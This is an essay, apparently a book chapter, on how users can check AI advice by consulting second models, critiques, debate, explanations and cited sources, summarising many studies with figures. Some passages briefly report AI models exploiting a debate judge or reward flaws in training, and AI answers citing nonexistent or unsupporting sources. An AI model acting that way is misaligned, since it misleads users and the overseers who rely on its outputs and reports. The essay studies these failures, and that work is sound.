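A user who doesn't know what to check can ask another AI system to help. She might put the same question to a second model, show it the first model's answer and ask what is wrong with it, or have two models argue for opposite answers while she decides between them. This helps only if the second model catches the first one's mistakes, but different models make many of the same mistakes.

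### Asking two models the same question

The woman taking sertraline could ask one model whether she can add bupropion, ask another model the same question in a separate conversation, and compare the answers. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, so she knows to look further. If both answers are yes, she will probably feel reassured, but how reassured she should be depends on how often both models give the same wrong answer.

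Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions (0.10 × 0.10). If they always fail on the same questions, both are wrong on 10%, and asking the second model reveals none of the first model's mistakes.

| Chance that one is wrong when the other is | Both wrong | They agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
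| 10% (independent) | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
| 100% (same mistakes) | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Models that share more mistakes also agree more often. Two chatbots that rarely contradict each other may therefore be like Goldman's guru and his followers, whose agreement with him adds no evidence that he is right.

### How many mistakes models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

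Recent models tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in 400 pairs from a benchmark that records the correct choice. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

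By these figures, two such models will both be wrong about 5% of the time. When they agree, they will be wrong almost 6% of the time, compared with about 8% for one model alone and less than 1% if their mistakes were independent. The second model would disagree with only about a third of the first one's mistakes, so the user would get no warning of the rest.

These models were judging responses rather than giving advice, and the overlap in their mistakes may be different for medical or legal questions. Some of the benchmark's recorded answers may also be wrong, in which case good models that answered correctly would appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that hard questions explained only part of the overlap.

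Choosing models from different companies did not help much in this study, because those models shared about as many mistakes as three Google models did with one another. The strongest models shared far fewer mistakes with small, freely available ones. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a user who consulted one would get many false alarms. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six strong ones, the majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

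Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests that asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 difficult science questions fifty times each. In 77% of the tests, at least four-fifths of its answers were the same, and in almost half of those the majority answer was wrong. Current models do much better on such questions, but a model can still make the same mistake consistently.

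Checking models only against one another can also miss their disagreements with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what students were getting wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between models was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the diagnoses that human raters had settled on was only 0.52 to 0.60. The human diagnoses may not all be right.

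Forecasting errors seem to overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong at once.

Agreement among models is better evidence when a question has many possible answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of models was unanimous and wrong on six of 198 science problems. It excluded two of the six and traced the other four to assumptions that the models shared. In one chemistry problem, for example, they all followed the convention of stating an enthalpy per mole. A 2% error rate is low enough for unanimity to be useful, but adding similar models to the panel is unlikely to reveal the remaining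 errors.

Models can also make the same mistake because the user gave them the same incomplete question. If the woman doesn't mention her seizure to either model, both may say that the combination is suitable for her, even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated.

### Asking a model to criticise an answer

The woman could give the second model her question and the first model's answer, rather than the question alone. She would ask what is wrong with the answer or missing from it, and what evidence would confirm each objection. She would then check the objections herself or take them to a pharmacist.

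This arrangement is better suited to catching omissions. If the critic objects that the answer never asked about seizures, she can check that specific claim against the leaflet in the packet. She needs to check because the critic can be wrong too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that criticism from models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics sometimes invented problems.

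When most answers are sound, even a fairly good critic may raise mostly false objections. An objection, like the user's own suspicion, is therefore a good reason to check an answer but not to reject it outright.

### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, a model argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. The judge can often ask questions, but only the model defending the answer replies. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the judge's position. If the man with the job offer asks about the drawbacks of going abroad, he hears about them from the same system that told him to go.

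In consultancy experiments, researchers often assign the model the wrong answer half of the time, which makes the user's task harder than in ordinary chatbot use. A chatbot normally gives the answer it would choose itself, which is usually right if the system is good. But when that answer is wrong, the user still has nobody to point out what the chatbot omitted.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable models are assigned opposite answers to a question and argue for them over several rounds, each reading what the other has said. A judge who knows less than either model then picks a winner. Developers who use debate for training reward the models for winning.

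Debate should favour the truth because a model arguing against a false claim needs to find only one flaw. If one model claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, the other can point out that Lee's two sessions overlap, so the organiser doesn't have to search for the clash.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work when the evidence is less clear-cut. Suppose one debater, Alice, argues that a method is sound because most of the 99 published papers on it support it, and says that 66 do. If the majority doesn't support it, at most 49 papers do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Her opponent, Bob, can pick one of the 66 at random for the judge to examine, with about a one in four chance of exposing a false claim. Ten such picks would expose at least one about 95% of the time.

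If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a mistake about one of them would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. They prove that honesty is then the best strategy for both debaters, assuming the judge's verdicts on the small claims are correct. However, the rule also prevents Alice from winning with a true claim if her only argument for it is this fragile.

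Debate can fail even when one side is honest. A dishonest debater may give a long argument whose flaw the opponent can't find in a reasonable time. The opponent may be right that the conclusion is false but unable to show the judge a faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Debate also fails if neither side brings up the decisive fact. Two models with the same blind spot could argue about bupropion without mentioning that it can cause seizures. And if the judge can't assess even the small claims, the more persuasive debater may win.

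### Human judges and ten discoveries

In early experiments with human judges, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that people judged more accurately after debates than after consultancy, where the consultant often obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. Later studies found smaller benefits or none when judges could see everything the debaters saw, which suggests that debate worked partly by bringing hidden evidence to the judge's attention.

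Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They divided 507 English speakers without expertise in the subjects among five versions of the experiment. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had existed, and half with a false one.

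Participants chose between two statements, one of them true, then saw an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each of at most 100 words. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement, which was true in some sessions and false in others. AI models also served as judges.

| Judge and arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
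|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |

The improvement among people who saw a debate was statistically significant, while consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. But the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, with 38 correct answers out of 92. After the debate they had 53, which is not reliably better than guessing. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can dislodge false beliefs than that it lets laypeople reliably identify the truth.

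When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' votes after a debate and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the debate with one another before their final decision did not improve their accuracy.

Debate significantly helped GPT-5.2 as a judge. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell, but the fall could be due to chance, and two Gemini models and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models had little to gain because their training data probably included the relevant facts, whereas people learned new facts from the debate. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them, so a few of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

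### Debate as a training signal

Developers are interested in debate partly because they need to know which answers to reward in training. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's work on programming and logic puzzles, where a computer can determine the correct verdict. A proposer model wrote and defended a solution, and in the debates a critic model could agree or disagree with it. Neither had to defend an answer it considered wrong, so the consultancy baseline, which had no critic, was closer to ordinary chatbot use than the baseline in the experiments with human judges.

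Debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. The scores give equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In these three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

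Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections against the problem. In the judge-critic pairings that didn't benefit, judges checked much less once there was a critic, and summarised its objections instead. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single critique may work about as well as a full debate and use less compute.

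The study measured how accurate the judges' verdicts were but did not train models on them. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that used debate for training. In one, models exploited flaws in the reward less than they did after standard training on AI feedback. In the other, models became better at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge.

A judge's occasional mistakes could do disproportionate harm in training. A learner trained on labelled examples can ordinarily keep its mistakes close to the number of wrong labels. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove that for some problems, a few wrong verdicts force even the best learner trained on debate verdicts to make many times as many mistakes. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real training would go wrong.

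### What a user can do with a second model

A user can already get a second answer and a critique from ordinary chatbots. The woman should ask for the second answer in a new conversation that doesn't mention the first, preferably with another company's model. If the answers differ, she should take both to a pharmacist. If they agree, she should be only slightly more confident and should still ask one of the models to criticise the answer.

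She can often make a disagreement easier to settle by asking which fact it depends on. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a similar method, in which models work together to reduce a dispute to simple points that a weaker judge can verify. One model might advise against bupropion because it assumes she has a history of seizures, while the other assumes she doesn't. She can settle that herself, though she may still need a pharmacist to tell her what the answer means for taking the drug.

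She shouldn't ask the models to discuss the question until they agree. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts, after instructing some copies to start from a false belief. A copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong one corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, models that were wrong changed their answers more often than models that were right, but the difference was statistically reliable only in panels of seven, not in panels of three.

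She can also stage a debate by asking one chatbot to argue that bupropion is suitable for her and another to argue that it isn't. But the evidence for debate comes from laboratory tasks in which researchers supplied the question and knew the correct answer. None of these experiments measured whether people made better decisions about their own lives after watching a debate. The mathematical guarantees for debate also depend on rules that ordinary chatbots don't enforce.

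A debate could bring up considerations the man with the job offer has missed, such as what would happen if his father fell ill while he was away. He could then check some of the factual claims on each side, such as how quickly he could get home. But either model can argue well for either choice, so he shouldn't go abroad just because the model arguing for it won.

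## What an explanation must do to inform reliance

A user can also ask a system to explain its advice, and most chatbots give reasons without being asked. Suppose the woman taking sertraline asks whether she can add bupropion and gets this reply:

"Yes. Sertraline mainly affects serotonin, while bupropion acts on dopamine and noradrenaline, so they complement each other. Psychiatrists have long combined them, and many patients find that bupropion relieves sertraline side effects such as tiredness."

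Another system might tell her this:

"Possibly. Bupropion is unsuitable for people who have ever had a seizure or an eating disorder, who are suddenly giving up heavy drinking or sedatives, or who have taken an MAOI (an older type of antidepressant) in the past two weeks. You can compare this list with the one in the package leaflet. If nothing on it applies to you, I suggest asking a pharmacist to check your doses."

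Every statement in the first reply may be true. But the system could give the same reasons to someone who has had a seizure, so they don't help the user judge whether the answer is right for her. The second reply is less reassuring but more useful, because she knows whether she has had a seizure and can check the leaflet for anything the system left off the list. The reply would let her catch the most dangerous mistake, though it doesn't prove that the combination is safe.

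### Why an answer is right and how the system reached it

Both replies give reasons to think the advice is right, but neither describes how the system arrived at it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) distinguish these two kinds of explanation in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. A mathematician may guess a result and only later find the proof she publishes. The proof shows why the result is true, but not how she thought of it.

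An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, and faithful if it accurately represents how the system produced its answer. Users often assume that a plausible explanation is also faithful. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions using ChatGPT, nine of them thought its replies explained more or less faithfully how it had reached its answers. Seeing it work through mathematical problems step by step encouraged this belief. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected it, and one said ChatGPT was trained to give answers that "look like an explanation".

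A reader can't tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful, and even developers find this hard to establish. The reasoning that many models write before they answer does influence the answer. But as Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, studies have found that it doesn't always reflect what determined the answer, and users often see only a summary, which a smaller model may have written.

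Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the user check the answer. If a lender showed a loan officer every number in its statistical model, the explanation would be perfectly faithful, but she still couldn't tell whether the applicant would repay. When a system draws a valid path through a maze, the user can check it, even if the system found the path some other way. Faithful explanations may be more useful over many decisions, because they can teach users what the system is good at.

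### Twenty-nine results

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they work as certificates. To support this, they reviewed 29 results from earlier studies in which people made decisions with an AI system's advice. They asked whether the person and the system together did better than either did alone, which researchers call complementary performance. This standard is demanding because a person can improve her results just by copying a better system, but copying can't make her better than the system.

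| Did the explanation let people verify the advice? | Beat both person and AI | Did not | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (5 results) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No (24 results) | 0 | 21 | 3 |

The five successes came from solving mazes, answering trivia and Wikipedia questions, and two multiple-choice tasks with interactive explanations. The other tasks included predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, estimating the price of an apartment and choosing a treatment for sepsis. In the three unclear cases, people also beat both when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

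Most of the failed explanations showed which features had influenced the system. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a system wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. That praise may be what influenced the system, but the review later calls the film terrible, and a reader has to read that far to discover the mistake. If someone instead asks where Einstein was born and the system highlights "Ulm" in a trustworthy biography, they can verify the answer by reading the sentence that contains it.

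Explanations of this sort sometimes expose an absurd reason, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because wrong answers often have credible reasons and right answers sometimes have bad ones. Even a user who correctly rejects an answer still has to find a better one.

### Sorting the results afterwards

The pattern in the table is very unlikely to be luck. Someone who picked five of the 29 results at random would have one chance in 118,755 of picking exactly the five successes. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and the classification left room for judgement. For example, they decided that written reasons allowed verification in a trivia game but not in a test of logical reasoning. In some tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation could have let people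 verify the answer when they had to decide. We therefore can't use the table to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the task. The studies also predate current AI systems, whose explanations are much better.

Making the prediction first would be more convincing. Fok and Weld offer one about a maze with three exits, where the system picks one as the nearest. They expect that drawing the shortest path to that exit won't help people much, since people would still have to work out the other two distances, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit will.

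Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also studied logical reasoning, but with a newer model. They gave people ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, 60% of which were right. Each group had 20 people.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong ones |
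|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People given ChatGPT-5's explanations did better than ChatGPT-5 itself on a kind of task where Fok and Weld had said explanations didn't allow verification. They could reply, I think correctly, that a good explanation of a logic question does allow it, because everything the reader needs is on the page. But if we decide which explanations were verifiable only after seeing which ones worked, no result could count against their thesis. The groups were also small, none of them worked without AI, and people still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

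Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on abstract visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised only their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) avoids the sorting problem by directly measuring how well a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It reports that making justifications more helpful in this way required outside information suited to the subject. The leaflet gives the woman that kind of information.

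People also have to act on what they can check. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence beside each claim in an AI system's answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the system less than they did with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

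### Judging reliance by its result or by the user's strategy

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate if the user accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is a poor standard. Suppose two people with identical finances apply for loans, a system predicts that both will repay, and a loan officer approves both. One repays and the other defaults. By this standard, the officer was right to follow the system in the first case and wrong in the second, although she could not have known which applicant would default.

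They prefer to ask whether the user relied on whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the system's. They call this strategy-graded reliance. By this standard, a user who follows a far more reliable system makes no mistake in relying on it, even in the rare case where the system is wrong.

A user deciding when to rely on a system can consider more than its general record. An experienced photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow because she knows that it underexposes snowy scenes. Similarly, a user who knows that a system's yes answers are almost always right can accept them all and check only the noes. She can also use the system's explanation, but Fok and Weld think this rarely improves her decisions about when to rely on the system unless the explanation helps her verify the answer.

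The strategic standard is fairer to users but harder to apply, because someone has to decide what the user could reasonably have expected. Most experiments therefore count outcomes, and their figures for overreliance need careful interpretation. Kim and colleagues, for example, used two-option questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, and an AI system that was right half the time, so following the system was no worse a strategy than guessing. The experiment is more informative about whether explanations make people follow right answers more readily than wrong ones.

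### Reasons for right answers and for wrong ones

Kim and colleagues published their plan before collecting the data, which limited their freedom to choose an analysis that suited the results. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, and some came with links to sources. The links had a different effect from the explanations, so the figures below are for answers without links.

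| | Right answer, no explanation | Right answer, explanation | Wrong answer, no explanation | Wrong answer, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who agreed | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of the justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Would ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

Explanations increased participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Agreement with right answers rose more, but Kim and colleagues did not report that difference as significant. Participants rated the reasons for wrong answers as highly as the reasons for right ones. Explanations also made them much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which might have uncovered a mistake.

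Greater reliance can still help if the system is accurate. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and users had reacted to its answers in the same way, explanations would have raised users' accuracy from about 63% to 72%. But they would have got 90% by accepting every answer. Explanations that work like this make people rely more on a system whether it is good or bad, without helping them notice when it is wrong.

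Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested explanations designed to mislead. Their 205 participants each saw 40 questions with an AI system's answers. Ten answers were right and had sound explanations, while 30 were wrong and had misleading ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on. When they named the explanation, as they did in about 65% of cases, their trust averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

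When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, their trust averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that knowledge offers some protection. The figures suggest that it mainly helped people recognise right answers, since they trusted wrong ones almost as much as people who relied on the explanation did. Participants may also have credited their own knowledge because they had recognised an answer as right. The study measured reported trust, not whether people would have acted on the advice, but it suggests that someone who knows nothing about medicines probably couldn't tell that an explanation was misleading.

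### Contradictions and omissions

Some faulty explanations contain enough information to show that the answer is wrong. One of Kim and colleagues' questions was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Dividing the first figure by the second gives roughly half, so even a reader who knew nothing about South America could refute the answer.

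Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. The drop fits Fok and Weld's thesis, because the contradiction let people check the answer, though they still accepted most of the wrong answers even when the explanation contained the refutation. Kim and colleagues also did not assign the contradictions to questions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

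In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's step-by-step reasoning about moral situations. Each of 800 people read the model's judgement of one situation, with its reasons, and said whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Flaw in the reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
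| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers found omissions hardest to notice, even though the question had prompted them to look for errors, a prompt that people don't get in everyday use. Confident wording also made readers less likely to report an error. The reassuring reply about bupropion contains no contradiction and may contain nothing made up, so its only flaw may be an omission, the kind of error these readers missed most often.

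### When users can watch the system reason

Many assistants now display some of their reasoning while the user waits. Lack and colleagues argue that this encourages people to defer to the assistants. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like a person thinking a problem through. This resemblance alone is not enough to make people defer, but if they also believe that AI knows better than they do, the visible reasoning can look like an expert's judgement.

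Their paper argues from existing research and reports no new experiment. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, provide more direct evidence. In a preregistered experiment, 752 people decided whether to hire job candidates, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. In the first 20 rounds, both the participants and the model saw the candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a personality rating, which mattered more than either education or experience, and the researchers told them that the model did not have it.

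Participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the model in 77.3% of these later decisions. Those who saw a short version of its reasoning agreed in 81.3%, and those who saw a long version in 81.7%. Seeing the reasoning also reduced how much participants gained from the personality ratings, which only they knew. The ratings improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without visible reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one.

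The loss was only two or three points, but the conditions favoured the participants, who had already committed to a decision and knew exactly what the model was missing. The woman who once had a seizure may not have that knowledge. Even sensible reasoning from the model about education and experience could draw attention away from personality.

Chen and colleagues did not measure whether participants thought of the model as human-like, so the experiment doesn't test the mechanism that Lack and colleagues propose. Lack and colleagues also recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. This seems too broad, because it would deprive the woman of the list she can compare with the leaflet, and people in the LSAT experiment corrected more mistakes when they saw the model's reasons. Lack and colleagues themselves cite experiments on skin diagnosis in which laypeople followed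 AI advice less critically when it came with explanations, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice, so a rule that ignores what readers know won't suit all of them.

### Learning from an explanation

Explanations can be useful even when they don't help with the decision at hand. Fok and Weld limit their thesis to individual decisions and accept that explanations can help developers find faults, help regulators audit a system, and teach people something new. From the second reply the woman learns that seizures matter, and she can mention hers the next time anyone suggests a new medicine. But if the explanation is false, she may carry the mistake into later decisions, where it will be harder to trace.

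Explanations can also teach users about the system. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people who had read a model's explanation of one answer were better at predicting how it would answer altered versions of the question, despite doubts about whether such explanations are faithful. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Better predictions could help a user decide which questions to bring to a system. But she might correctly predict that it will overlook her seizure and still need someone else to tell her why that matters.

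An explanation may also reveal that the system misunderstood the question. If the reply begins "Since you are replacing sertraline with bupropion", the woman, who wants to take both, can see at once that it is about the wrong plan. Fok and Weld could count this as verification, since they treat verification as a matter of degree and she has checked one premise. But if anything that exposes a mistake counts as verification, the thesis is nearly circular, and Fok and Weld concede that it may look self-evident. The thesis is still useful in practice because they found that most research had aimed at making systems interpretable or their explanations faithful, and few of the resulting explanations helped people check an answer.

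The man with the job offer instead needs an explanation that shows which assumptions the system made about his values, so that he can correct them. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) notes that research on reliance has mostly used questions with objective answers, whereas many everyday decisions require people to make trade-offs that depend on their own circumstances.

Faithfulness matters more here than for a maze, because he wants to know what the recommendation depends on. The system may cite his career when it was responding to his enthusiastic tone. Repeating the request in a new conversation, in a different tone, would help him check. If the explanation mentions something he hadn't considered, such as who would look after his father in an emergency, he should think about it even if it didn't influence the system's answer.

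## What cited sources can and cannot establish

Many AI systems search the web before they answer and link to the pages they found. Suppose the woman taking sertraline reads that patients tolerate it well in combination with bupropion, with a link to a clinical trial. She can't judge the system's knowledge of pharmacology, but she may trust the researchers who ran the trial and the journal that published it. Whether she can rely on them instead of the system depends on what the link leads to and whether she opens it.

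### Five questions about one link

In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) ask whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. It helps to ask separately whether the source is reliable and whether it represents the wider evidence, because a citation can pass any four of these five tests and fail the remaining one. The table applies all five tests to an invented trial of 60 patients.

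| Question | What she can find out | What she would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trial exist? | Whether the link opens and a search finds the title | Little, unless the reference is too vague to trace |
| Does it support the claim? | Whether the summary reports that patients tolerated the combination | That "tolerated" meant only that few patients dropped out |
| Is it reliable? | Who published it and who paid for it | That 60 patients are too few to reveal a rare danger |
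| Does it represent the wider evidence? | Whether the package leaflet or an official guideline agrees | Larger trials with different results |
| Does it apply to her? | Her own age, doses and medical history | That the researchers excluded anyone who had ever had a seizure |

A small trial can easily miss a rare side effect. If a drug combination caused a seizure in one patient in 250, a trial of 60 patients would record no seizures 79% of the time (0.996⁶⁰). Even an honest report of a trial without seizures would therefore provide very little information about the risk.

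Some users don't make even the easiest check, which is whether a cited source exists. Courts have punished lawyers for filing references to decisions that don't exist, and *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a database that by May 2026 listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations. A vague reference can also be hard to trace. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave references by author and year, such as "Wolfe et al., 2016", which returns over 600 results in PubMed, the main database of medical research. Tracing one such reference took roughly two to five minutes.

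In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands described checking an AI system's references by looking at each source's reliability and methods. The woman can recognise the name of a health service, but unlike a doctor, she probably can't assess a trial's methods.

### How often the sources support the answer

In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built SourceCheckup, an automated test of whether cited pages support medical answers. They put 1,200 questions to five models and collected more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 judged whether each source supported its statement, and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. According to Peng and Feng's summary of the results, working links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even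 when the model had looked up documents before writing it.

A much more recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes above the search results. In September 2026, the researchers searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, and 96% produced an overview. A program compared each cited statement with the pages cited for it and found support for 47%. The program was stricter than human coders on a sample of 100 statements, so the researchers corrected the figure to 57% (95% interval, 45% to 69%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction.

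Another 21% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. A reader who opened every link would have found support for about 35% of the factual statements, not counting headings and conversational remarks. The figure would rise to 48% if every page the program couldn't read supported the statement it was cited for.

These questions were longer and harder than most search queries. Agnoli and colleagues cite an earlier study of simpler, non-medical questions in which only 11% of claims lacked support, but that study used a different method.

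An unsupported statement may still be true. When Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against doctors' criteria, the share of supported statements had almost no correlation (0.01) with accuracy and completeness. Overviews without sources scored 40.4% of the points, and those with sources scored 39.2%. This may be because Gemini writes its answer first and then searches for matching pages, but the study couldn't test this. The study also compared whole answers, not individual statements, and 89% of the lost accuracy points came from missing content, which has no link to check. A supported statement could therefore still be more likely to be true than an unsupported one.

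*OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited three models from Chinese developers on unsolved biomedical research questions. Almost all the citations were real, but GLM-5.1 often invented clinical trial identifiers. Fewer than half of the real citations fully supported the claims they were cited for.

| Model | Real citations checked | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4% | 39% | 57% |
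| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41% | 46% | 13% |

Overall, 37% of the citations fully supported their claims, and 84% gave at least partial support. The choice of grader made less difference than the choice of whether to count partial support. A GLM model rated 15.9% of the citations as giving no support, and Claude Opus rated 10.6% that way.

Some answers have no sources because the system never looked for any. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini could search the web but did so for only 50% of requests, and it still wrote substantial answers when it didn't search. Google's gemini-3.5-flash showed signs of searching for 88%. The audit accessed these models through APIs, the interfaces that programmers use. For the same questions, the consumer products gave 14.0 citations per answer, compared with 9.4 through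 the APIs, so a test of a model may not show what users of the product see.

### Who opens the links

In the preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues, some of Theta's answers came with three links. The table gives the results for answers without an explanation.

| | Right answer, no links | Right answer, links | Wrong answer, no links | Wrong answer, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who agreed | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
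| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.50 | 4.92 | 5.43 |
| Would ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 34.4% | 65.3% | 47.1% |

Unlike explanations, links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, links would have raised their accuracy from about 63% to 69%.

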